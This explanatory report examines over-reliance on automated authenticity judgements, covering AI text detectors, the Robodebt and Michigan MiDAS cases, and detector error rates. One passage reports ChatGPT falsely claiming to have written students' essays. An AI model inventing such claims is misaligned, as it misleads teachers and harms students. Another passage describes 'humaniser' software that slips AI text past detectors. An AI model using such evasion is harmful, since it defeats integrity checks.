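# Using AI to Judge What Is Genuine: Lessons from Cases of Over-reliance on Automated Decisions

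## Authenticity judgements and how people come to over-rely on machines

An authenticity judgement is a decision on whether a thing or a person is what someone claims it to be. Teachers, insurers, banks, newsrooms and police forces all make such judgements, each of which answers one of three questions. The first is who made something, as when a lecturer wonders whether a student wrote the essay she handed in. The second is whether anyone has altered it, as when an insurer checks whether someone added the dent to a photograph of a car door. The third is whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a caller gives a customer's name and asks the bank to move money. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, an unaltered photograph may show somebody else's car, and a fraudster may play the bank a genuine recording of a customer's voice.

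Institutions in all these settings now fail students, refuse claims and arrest suspects partly on the basis of what software reports. The tools make mistakes, and the people who use them often treat a mistaken answer as final. This habit is older than AI, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, notes that researchers first recognised it in aviation and healthcare, fields that have long relied on automated aids.

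### The tools and their errors

A *detector* is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made or altered a text, image, video or sound. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, dates the first detector for AI writing to January 2023 and says dozens are now on the market. A *matching system* compares a face or voice with stored samples and reports how alike they are. A *provenance record* is information on where an item came from and how it changed. It can be signed metadata that a camera attaches to a picture, a watermark that an image generator embeds, or a document's draft history.

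Detectors and matching systems usually give a *score*, such as a percentage. Someone must then choose a *threshold*, the score above which users treat an item as flagged, which is a policy decision. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026), which argues against AI detectors in education, cites a college that tells staff to investigate any paper scoring 25 per cent or more on Turnitin's AI detector. If the college raised the threshold to 60 per cent, it would accuse fewer honest students but miss more machine-written essays.

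A *false positive* occurs when the tool reports finding something that is not there. A *false negative* occurs when the tool misses something it was meant to find. Who is harmed by these errors depends on the tool.

| What the tool looks for | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text | An honest student comes under suspicion | A machine-written essay earns a mark |
| Signs of a forged image | An insurer doubts a true photograph | The insurer pays a faked claim |
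| A face on file that matches a suspect's | Police get the name of someone who was not there | The suspect is on file and the search misses him |
| An impostor on the telephone | The bank locks out its own customer | The bank lets a thief in |

False positives and false negatives swap if the same tool looks for the opposite thing. If the bank's software looks for a match with the customer's voice rather than for an impostor, letting the thief in becomes a false positive. An error rate in a sales brochure therefore means little unless the buyer knows what counts as a positive. A false positive rate of 1 per cent also does not mean that a flag is 99 per cent likely to be right, because that likelihood also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items checked that really are what the tool looks for.

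### Relying too much

*Over-reliance* means giving a tool's answer more weight than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. Experimenters tend to define it by the outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people who take advice from AI, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. That works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct answer, but a dean with a flagged essay does not know it and may never find out. She can still ask how accurate the tool is on similar essays, and whether she is giving its answer more weight than that accuracy justifies. Under the first, wider definition, a dean who expels a student on the score alone has over-relied on the tool even if the student did cheat.

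Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and note that a person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. For example, an investigator who distrusts a detector but signs a referral based on its result has still relied on it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and adds that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes the opposite tendency, in which decision-makers reject a system's suggestions on principle. False alarms often cause people to stop using an aid altogether, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026)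 notes, and reviewers who dismiss every flag lose the correct ones too.

Automation bias produces two errors. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong flag, as when a lecturer reports an honest student because the detector gave a high score. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the tool raised no flag, as when a lecturer marks a machine-written essay as usual because the score was low. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in one experiment with medical students. Checking flagged cases properly guards only against commission errors. Catching omission errors requires someone to examine unflagged cases, and few institutions set aside time for that. A false accusation harms an individual who may complain, whereas a missed forgery benefits the forger and slightly harms everyone else. Bassett and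 colleagues add that a detector with no false positives would still catch mainly the students who were bad at evading it.

Laziness only partly explains why people over-rely on machines. Bengio and colleagues report that people also follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of error or believe the system performs better than they do. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adds that officials have an incentive to defer to the system, because they have to explain themselves if they override it and turn out to be wrong. They may also feel unqualified to challenge software that works on specialised data. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people consulted all the information they needed and still made the commission error of following wrong advice.

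A flag can also change what people see afterwards. Bassett and colleagues describe a lecturer who gets a high AI score and then searches the essay for supposed hallmarks of AI writing, such as lists, em dashes or the word "delve". She finds some, because human writers use them too. The case still rests on one piece of evidence, although it now seems to rest on two. *Independent evidence* is evidence that would have come out the same if the tool had never given its answer, and a search prompted by the flag, in a text full of ambiguous features, doesn't provide it.

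### Who makes the decision

An institution may let software decide, or let software advise a person who decides, and many organisations misdescribe which of these they do. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at recruitment software, most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who can see every applicant's answers beside a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review them all, but she reads the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

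The EDPS paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under a system's influence. It recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an institution should treat the system as though it were acting alone. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, says a person's involvement would count only if they review every decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant facts. Spot checks would not be enough, because they leave some people with no review at all. For authenticity judgements, *human review* means that a person examines a flagged case and has the power to reject the flag.

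The hiring manager neglected applicants with bad scores, whereas people checking authenticity tend to neglect work that the software hasn't flagged. A lecturer with 200 essays and ten flags will read the ten and accept the software's result for the other 190. A university can thus have a policy that staff make all the decisions, while in practice staff decide only which of the flagged students to accuse and the software clears the rest.

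### Why mistakes stay hidden

A driver whose satnav sends her to a closed bridge learns of the error when she gets there. Authenticity judgements are seldom corrected this way, partly because often nobody establishes the truth. A plagiarism checker points to another text, which a lecturer can open and compare. By contrast, an AI detector, as Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* explains, offers only a statistical guess from patterns in the writing, and staff who run it on real student work cannot check whether it was right.

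Bassett and colleagues argue that detector scores, stylistic tells, a change from earlier work and missing drafts can never, in any combination, make misconduct more likely than not. Their reasons do not support so strong a claim, because weak clues can add up if they come from separate sources, and whether these do depends on the case. They do seem right that a lecturer has nowhere to look up whether misconduct occurred. This is less of a problem with faces and photographs. A man picked out by a face search may have witnesses who saw him at work forty miles away, and the original of a doctored picture sometimes turns up.

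Even people who try to collect verified answers about authenticity often don't get them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studies a Reddit forum whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. In 898 posts, the submitter claimed to know the answer and was testing the other members. A program asked each of these submitters for the answer, but only 329 of the posts ended up with a verified label. The forum has no such procedure for posts by people who were unsure, which is the usual situation.

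The study also gives reason not to drop the tool and rely on human judgement alone. On the 285 posts that Elmas could score, the crowd was right 72 per cent of the time. It mistook 55 of 166 real items for AI and missed 24 of 119 AI items, and over the year it became more likely to mistake real material for fake. The submitters had picked the items as challenges, so everyday material may be easier to judge. Still, a reviewer may already be inclined to believe that a flagged item is AI before examining it.

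A university formally has to prove misconduct, but Bassett and colleagues observe that in practice the accused student often has to show that she did *not* use AI, which is hard because something that never happened leaves no trace. Drafts help students who kept them, but they are weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI agents can now write and revise a document step by step and leave a history that looks human. The owner of a genuine photograph has a similar difficulty, because social platforms often strip the metadata and the picture can arrive with no record at all. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence about whether an essay or a photograph is genuine.

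Finally, the tool's user may never hear of a mistake. A student who accepts a penalty just to end the matter is recorded as a confirmed case. Bassett and colleagues compare such admissions to confessions under duress. A detailed, freely given account deserves more weight, but a bare "yes" in a disciplinary meeting deserves little. A forger whose work passes as genuine has no reason to report the error. The EDPS paper points out that people do not always know that an automated system has assessed them, and people cannot dispute a score they do not know about. The user therefore sees a long run of flags that nobody overturned, which is also what they would see if the tool were accurate.

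### What the known cases can show

The same silence leaves the public record of failures incomplete. A wrong judgement comes to light when the person affected learns that a tool was used, disputes the result, has the means to keep disputing it (a lawyer, an alibi, an interested journalist) and gets an outcome that someone publishes. Cases drop out at every stage. People who paid, withdrew or pleaded guilty are mostly missing from the record, and false negatives hardly appear at all.

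The known cases cannot give an error rate, because the count of errors is incomplete and usually nobody outside the institution knows how many times it used the tool. Ten known errors could come from software that fails once in a hundred uses or once in a million. The cases are also a poor basis for comparing tools, since the one with the worst reputation may have more users, or users in a country where courts and newspapers investigate more thoroughly. On a related subject, Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the prevalence of harms from AI-generated content remain limited, and probably nobody has counted mistaken judgements about authenticity more carefully.

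Cases are good evidence of how a failure happens because a court file or inquiry report can establish who saw the score, what they took it to mean, what contrary evidence they had and who could have stopped the process. One such file is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. When the same fault appears in several different kinds of institution, local bad luck is a poor explanation. Some of the fullest records come from public inquiries into Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by automated calculation, and Horizon, the British Post Office's branch accounting system. Neither system judged authenticity. Someone with the records can work out the correct figure for a debt or a branch balance, but no such calculation can settle who wrote an essay. These inquiries are therefore more useful for understanding how organisations treat warnings and complaints than how detectors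 err.

Making an authenticity judgement, or reviewing someone else's, can be done in steps. The first, before using a tool, is to find out what it measures and how often it is wrong on similar material. The second is to convert any score into a probability and, if the tool has flagged hundreds of people at once, to test the result before acting on any of it. The third is to examine the individual case, which involves keeping later evidence independent of the flag, giving the human reviewer a real chance to disagree, looking for evidence of origin outside the tool, and letting the accused person respond. The fourth is to record and disclose errors and be ready to stop using the tool. The last is to check that the whole procedure complies with the law and the tool maker's terms.

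## Check what the tool measures: Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

Before relying on a tool, an institution should write down what the tool measures and what fact the institution has to decide, because the two are often different. For example, a shop assistant selling alcohol needs to know a customer's age but judges it by how old the customer looks. Appearance is a *stand-in*, something observable that tends to accompany the fact in dispute but is not that fact. Stand-ins are useful and hard to avoid, but a decision based on one is only as reliable as the link between the stand-in and the fact.

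The officials who ran Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS, a fraud-detection system in the American state of Michigan, treated a proxy as if it were the fact they needed to establish. This happened hundreds of thousands of times with Robodebt and tens of thousands of times with MiDAS.

### Robodebt: a yearly average in place of a fortnight's pay

Australian benefit rates depend on how much a claimant earns each fortnight, which claimants report to the benefits agency, Centrelink. The tax office separately records their income over longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services compared the two from about July 2015 to November 2019. The department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period to get a notional income for each fortnight. If this was higher than the income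 the person had reported, the department suspected an overpayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the next 13 while she is on benefit. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to have been overpaid A$500 thirteen times and to owe A$6,500, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her income by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but she drew no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the apparent debt.

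Now suppose a man earns A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claims benefit for half of them and hides his wages. His tax record also shows A$26,000, and his average is also A$1,000 a fortnight, but his debt is real. Nobody can use even an accurate yearly figure to tell these two people apart, because the benefit depends on when the money came in and a yearly total doesn't show that.

Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady. *Robodebt*, a case study of the scheme (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), cites research showing that most welfare recipients' earnings vary a great deal over the year. Many people claim for part of a year because their work has stopped or started, so the department was using averages for the people whose earnings they were least likely to reflect.

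A payslip would have distinguished the woman from the man in minutes, but the department had set up the scheme partly to save labour costs, and it left the people it suspected to find their own payslips. Clarke and colleagues report that the department sent letters to more than a million current and former clients, most of them generated automatically. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, a news summary of the later public inquiry, debt notices then went out without human oversight. The supposed overpayments went back to the financial year 2010–11, so people might have to document wages from jobs they had left years before. If they failed to explain the discrepancy, the department decided they owed the money and took it from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. People could therefore end up with a debt because a former employer had closed or a letter had gone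 to an old address, regardless of what they had earned.

Government lawyers had seen the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the calculation to use actual fortnightly income, according to the inquiry's account, which Justice Beach quotes in the 2026 judgment. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that then went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

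A tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging as proof of a debt in numerous decisions, but the scheme continued. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging, and the then prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Morrison had approved the development of the plan in 2015, as minister for social services. The royal commission, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings,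 recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

According to Justice Beach, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. A first class action settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. Most claimants can either take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000 or have their claim assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if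 a debt contributed to the death. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well over what the government had hoped to save.

Some of the 433,000 people had been overpaid. The settlement has a category for people whose debts the department later recalculated by a proper method, and who turned out to owe at least as much as it had taken from them. Averaging sometimes identified a real overpayment, as it would for the man who hid his wages. The government had no right to claim the A$1.763 billion on that evidence, but people did owe some unknown part of it.

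### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Under Robodebt, the Australian government told people they owed money. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide that people had lied.

The agency began using the software in October 2013. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* (2022) explains that the software searched for discrepancies in the records of people who were claiming unemployment benefits or had claimed them in the previous six years. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and another asked why they had believed they were entitled to them. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to answer. The claimant had no chance to present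 evidence. Justia's summary of a lawsuit by four claimants, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), adds their allegations that the questionnaire did not explain why they were under suspicion and that no person took part in the decision.

One kind of discrepancy closely resembled Robodebt's. Michigan's claimants reported their earnings by the week, while employers reported wages by the quarter. Someone who earned $650 a week for six weeks and was then unemployed for seven would have a quarterly total of $3,900. That averages $300 a week over the quarter, including the seven weeks for which she had correctly reported nothing. According to the claimants in the Cahoo case, MiDAS automatically found fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week but had earned something that quarter. The system also often lacked information it needed because of a fault in importing records, according to Government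 Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a newspaper investigation.

A finding of fraud also requires intent. A person can receive too much benefit because she misunderstood a form, because her employer reported late or because the agency made a mistake. A mismatch in the records may be evidence of an overpayment, but it is very little evidence of intent, and failing to answer a questionnaire that she never opened is no evidence of it at all. Associated Press (2017) reported that state law set the penalty for fraud at 400 per cent, so an overpayment of $1,000 could bring a penalty of $4,000 on top of the repayment.

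The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the cases of two of the people who sued. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. It did not properly review what he had sent until after that, and in September 2015 it declared its findings void because he had been entitled to the benefits all along. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online benefits account he had stopped using when his payments ended. The agency took his tax refunds too, then decided in his favour and returned the money.

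The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Newspapers usually quote the result of its first review, which covered 22,427 cases that the computer alone had decided. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count: 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, were not fraud. The final review covered far more cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a statement from the unemployment agency's parent body, gives these figures for people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

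| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| An investigator, after a flag from the computer | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent, and began refunding $20.8 million.

A reversal does not prove that the original finding was wrong. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a report from halfway through the second stage, explains that the agency reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may have been hiding income. A finding that survived the review could also be wrong. Lillian Scott, the claimant in the Court of Appeals case, said that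 she learned of the accusation only when she telephoned the agency in 2016. After its review, the agency told her in summary terms that there was no basis to reconsider. Five years later the court set aside findings against her on procedural grounds, without deciding whether she had committed fraud. The 85 per cent is still damning, but it is best read as the share of the computer's findings that the agency could not support when it looked again.

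The investigators' record is perhaps more worrying for an institution that plans to rely on human review. The agency reversed nearly half of the findings they had handled. They still did better than the computer alone, though they may have received different kinds of cases. According to the mid-2017 report, the main reason for the reversals in that group, present in 72 per cent of them, was that the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Investigators who work from the same average as the computer will tend to repeat its mistake. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. The agency could have contacted these claimants before accusing them.

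According to the final statement, in most of the reversals people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, unless the cases that the computer decided alone were very different. But in both accounts a proxy failed, either averaged wages as evidence of an overpayment or an overpayment as evidence of intent.

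The agency settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 by making its new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In Bauserman's case, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of breach of their constitutional rights, and the parties agreed on $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The money reached a minority of those affected. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people who first lost property on or after 9 March 2015, and MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people claimed.

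### What an authenticity tool measures

An AI detector's score has the same two gaps as Michigan's wage records. It measures how closely a text resembles the text that language models produce. A lecturer who treats it as proof of cheating assumes both that a model wrote the text and that the student meant to pass it off as her own. The first assumption can be wrong if the student writes in a plain, predictable style. The second can be wrong even when the detector is right. She may have used a translation or editing tool that she believed the rules allowed, or the course may have permitted AI for some parts of the work and explained this badly. Better software could make the first mistake less common, but even a perfectly accurate detector would not show what the student intended.

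Other tools leave gaps of their own, and some of them lead an institution to clear people wrongly.

| Tool | What its output reports | What the institution wants to know | How they can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | Two pictures look alike | Whether this man robbed the shop | The picture shows someone who resembles him |
| Check for image editing | Someone changed the file | Whether the customer faked the damage | She cropped the photograph to fit an upload form |
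| Voice matching | The voice resembles a stored sample | Whether the customer is on the line | A thief is using a cloned voice |
| Signed camera metadata | A particular camera took the picture | Whether the event took place | The camera photographed a screen |

A reviewer can fill in the last column for any tool by assuming that the output is correct but the accusation is false, and then asking how both could be true. If she can think of an ordinary explanation, the output alone does not prove the accusation. For Robodebt, the explanation was that someone had worked for half the year, which an official could have thought of without knowing anything about software.

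Some outputs are not even an indirect measure of what the user wants to know. In May 2023 the Washington Post and Rolling Stone reported that an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce had pasted his students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. When the answer was yes, he told the class that he would withhold credit for the work. His email went out just after graduation weekend and cast doubt on the diplomas of students who had taken part in the ceremony. The university later said that nobody had failed or been barred from graduating over the matter, though some students received a temporary "incomplete" grade while the instructor looked into their work.

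ChatGPT had no way to check whether it had written the students' essays. A chatbot produces a reply by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, may store users' conversations, but the model that answered the instructor had no access to his students' accounts, and it does not keep a list of what it has written. Some chatbots can now search a user's earlier chats, but that would show the instructor only his own. When asked whether it wrote an essay, the model gives an answer that sounds plausible, and "yes" often does. OpenAI warns teachers that ChatGPT sometimes makes up answers to this question.

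A detector at least computes its score from features that differ, on average, between human and machine writing, but nobody has shown that a chatbot's claim to have written a text is linked to whether it did. The instructor could have found this out by pasting in something he had written himself. Rolling Stone reported that a Reddit user tried this with a passage from the instructor's doctoral dissertation, and ChatGPT replied that a program like itself could have written it.

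### When a stand-in is good enough

A defender of these tools might object that every test uses a stand-in. A thermometer measures the expansion of a liquid, and a breath test measures the alcohol in a driver's breath. Checking everything directly would also be expensive. Clarke and colleagues cite official estimates of A$1.5 billion to A$4 billion a year in Australian welfare overpayments, although other estimates are less than a tenth of that. A government that could act only on perfect evidence would recover little of this money.

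Stand-ins are indeed unavoidable, but the breath test has advantages that the average lacked. Scientists understand why alcohol in the breath tracks alcohol in the blood, and technicians can check the device against samples of known strength. If a driver disputes the result, a blood test can often settle it. In many countries, driving above a set alcohol level is also an offence in itself, so a court does not have to infer that the driver was unfit to drive. Australian law, by contrast, based benefits on actual fortnightly income, not on an average. University rules usually define misconduct as passing off someone else's work as one's own, so a detector's score is a stand-in too. A university could in theory ban high scores instead, but it would then be punishing students for how their sentences read.

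Where the rules do not settle the matter, the institution needs evidence that the link between what the tool measures and what it is used to judge holds for the people being judged. Robodebt's income averaging would have passed a trial on office workers who earned the same salary all year, so the department needed to test it on casual workers whose fortnightly pay it already knew. Similarly, good results on professional journalism are not evidence that a detector works on first-year lab reports.

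How strong that evidence must be depends on what follows from the output. A weak stand-in can be a reasonable way to choose whom to ask, and the 2026 settlement reflects the difference between asking and deciding. It pays nothing to people who were flagged in the same way as everyone else but answered the department's letter with income details, if the department then worked out their debt from those details. The letters were still harmful, because the department asked people to find old records and treated silence as an admission. A lecturer who uses a detector's score as a reason to ask about an essay should therefore decide beforehand not to treat a missing draft or an unanswered email as proof that the score is right. She should also know how often the detector flags honest work, since a tool that does so regularly is a poor reason even to ask.

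## Find out how often detection tools are wrong

In most tests from 2026, the best commercial text detectors flagged less than 1 per cent of prose that people wrote before ChatGPT existed as AI-written. They catch nearly everything a chatbot writes in answer to a plain request, but they miss much more when someone has tried to disguise it. Both software and people do considerably worse with images. These results apply to particular products and material, and knowing roughly how the tools produce their scores makes it easier to judge whether the results carry over to a new case.

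### How text detectors work

One method measures how predictable a text is. A language model, the software behind a chatbot, gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works on fragments of words, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.) A detector can run an essay through such a model and record the probability of each word the writer actually chose. If these probabilities are $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, the *perplexity* of the text is

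$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

In the sentence "The kettle is boiling", a model might give "The" a probability of 0.2, "kettle" 0.01, "is" 0.25 and "boiling" 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10, the same as if every word had been one of ten equally likely choices. If the last word were "sulking", with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity would rise to 100. A single odd word has much less effect in a 500-word essay, which is one reason detectors need a reasonable amount of text.

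Chatbots mostly pick probable words, so their prose tends to have low perplexity. Human prose tends to have more surprising words, spaced less evenly, so some detectors also measure *burstiness*, or how much the predictability varies across the text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, says that one of them, GPTZero, relies on both.

The other main method is a *classifier*. Its developers collect many texts known to be written by humans or machines and train a neural network to tell them apart. They do not tell the network what to look for, so it may use vocabulary, punctuation, sentence rhythm or any other difference between the two groups. Epoch AI classes Pangram and Originality.ai as classifiers. Pangram's maker also uses "hard-negative mining", finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retraining it on them. This can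 greatly lower the false positive rate, but a classifier may still fail on writing unlike anything its developers collected.

### Why human writing gets flagged

Perplexity is unreliable for well-known texts. The opening of the American Declaration of Independence appears so often in language models' training data that a model can predict almost every word, which brings the passage's perplexity close to 1, the lowest possible value. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would rate this passage, written by Thomas Jefferson, as more likely to be machine-generated than text from a chatbot.

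Less famous authors can have the same problem. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* describes how Janelle Shane, a science blogger, tested passages from her 2019 book in late 2022. One detector reported 98.7 per cent confidence that a machine had written one of them. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. This may explain Shane's result, but it does not affect unpublished essays.

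Formulaic writing can be predictable even if it was not in any model's training data. Lab reports describe their methods in much the same words, and there are only so many ways to begin a cover letter. Editing can also make writing more predictable, because editors often replace unusual words with expected ones and even out the sentences. In both cases the writer has followed the rules of the genre, and a lecturer who sets a strict template should expect less varied work.

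A classifier may also penalise formal academic writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, along with versions rewritten by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Texts with more long words and more standard academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores. The correlations were modest, and because they cover human originals and AI rewrites together, they may partly reflect Gemini using such words more often. Still, it would be unwise to assume that only plain writers are at risk.

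The most common difficulty in practice is text edited by AI. When Karr and colleagues gave Gemini only the abstract and asked it to refine the prose, Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 per cent of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. Whether these are false positives depends on the institution's rule. Gemini did rewrite the sentences, and the prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, but the research and the claims belonged to the original authors. A university that bans all AI rewriting could call the flags correct, while one that allows students to polish their own drafts with AI would have to count them as mistakes.

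### Results on human writing

To measure false positives, testers need writing that they know came from people. Such writing has been hard to find since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so most testers use older texts. Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of what AI search engines cite, used 200 texts ranging from research abstracts to Reddit posts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays from applicants to an American master's programme in public policy, which are closer to student work.

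A test published in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* in June 2026 is useful because it includes Turnitin, which many universities already have. NPR reports that the researchers ran four detectors on 160 academic papers, including 40 graduate theses from before ChatGPT. Copyleaks and Pangram found no AI text in the theses. Turnitin gave 37 of them a score of zero and the other three a result below 20 per cent, a range where it shows an asterisk instead of a number because the result is uncertain. GPTZero put the AI share of the theses at 1 to 5 per cent, too little to reasonably treat as a flag.

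| Test | Human writing | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged | Other tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science | 0 | 0 | Originality.ai: 19 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0 | 0 | |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts of many kinds | 0 | 0 | |
| June 2026 journal test | 40 graduate theses | 0 | 0 | Turnitin: 0; Copyleaks: 0 |
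| Isley and colleagues | Applicants with several essays each | 0.3 per cent of applicants | 0.8 per cent of applicants | |

A tool with a zero in this table may still sometimes make the mistake. If a tester checks *n* texts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. That is about 7 per cent for the 40 theses and 0.6 per cent for Epoch AI's 495 passages. The Epoch AI figure should be slightly higher, because the test used five passages from each author, and a detector that is right about one will probably be right about the other four. Epoch AI's results also varied by genre. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, and it flagged 10 per cent of the human-written fiction passages.

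The admissions essays are probably the best evidence. Detector makers may have trained their classifiers on published abstracts and old blog posts, which would make those texts unusually easy to recognise as human. They are much less likely to have had private application essays. The admissions figures also count people rather than texts, so an applicant with five honest essays had five chances to be flagged.

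Still, error rates measured on old writing may not hold for recent writing. People who read chatbot prose every day may pick up its habits, and many now write with software that suggests the next phrase. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15 per cent of abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 9 per cent. The rates were highest in theology and political science, which they take as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across subjects. AI use seems at least as likely an explanation, because neither tool flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in those two fields. But nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI, so the number of wrong flags is unknown.

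### How much AI writing gets through

The leading detectors miss very little AI writing produced from simple prompts. Epoch AI gave three of 2026's leading chatbot models basic instructions, such as to write a short story about a lost dog, and no detector missed more than 2 of the 297 passages. To test disguised writing, Epoch AI also showed the models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 30 of these 297 imitations, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53. Each detector missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote.

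Software sold to disguise AI text works better still. Karr and colleagues put their AI rewrites through a commercial "humaniser" called Undetectable AI, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed more than 96 per cent of them. The researchers did not check whether the results still made scientific sense, so a careful reader might have caught some. An honest student who asks a chatbot to tidy her own paragraphs is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who has it write the whole paper and then pays for software to disguise it.

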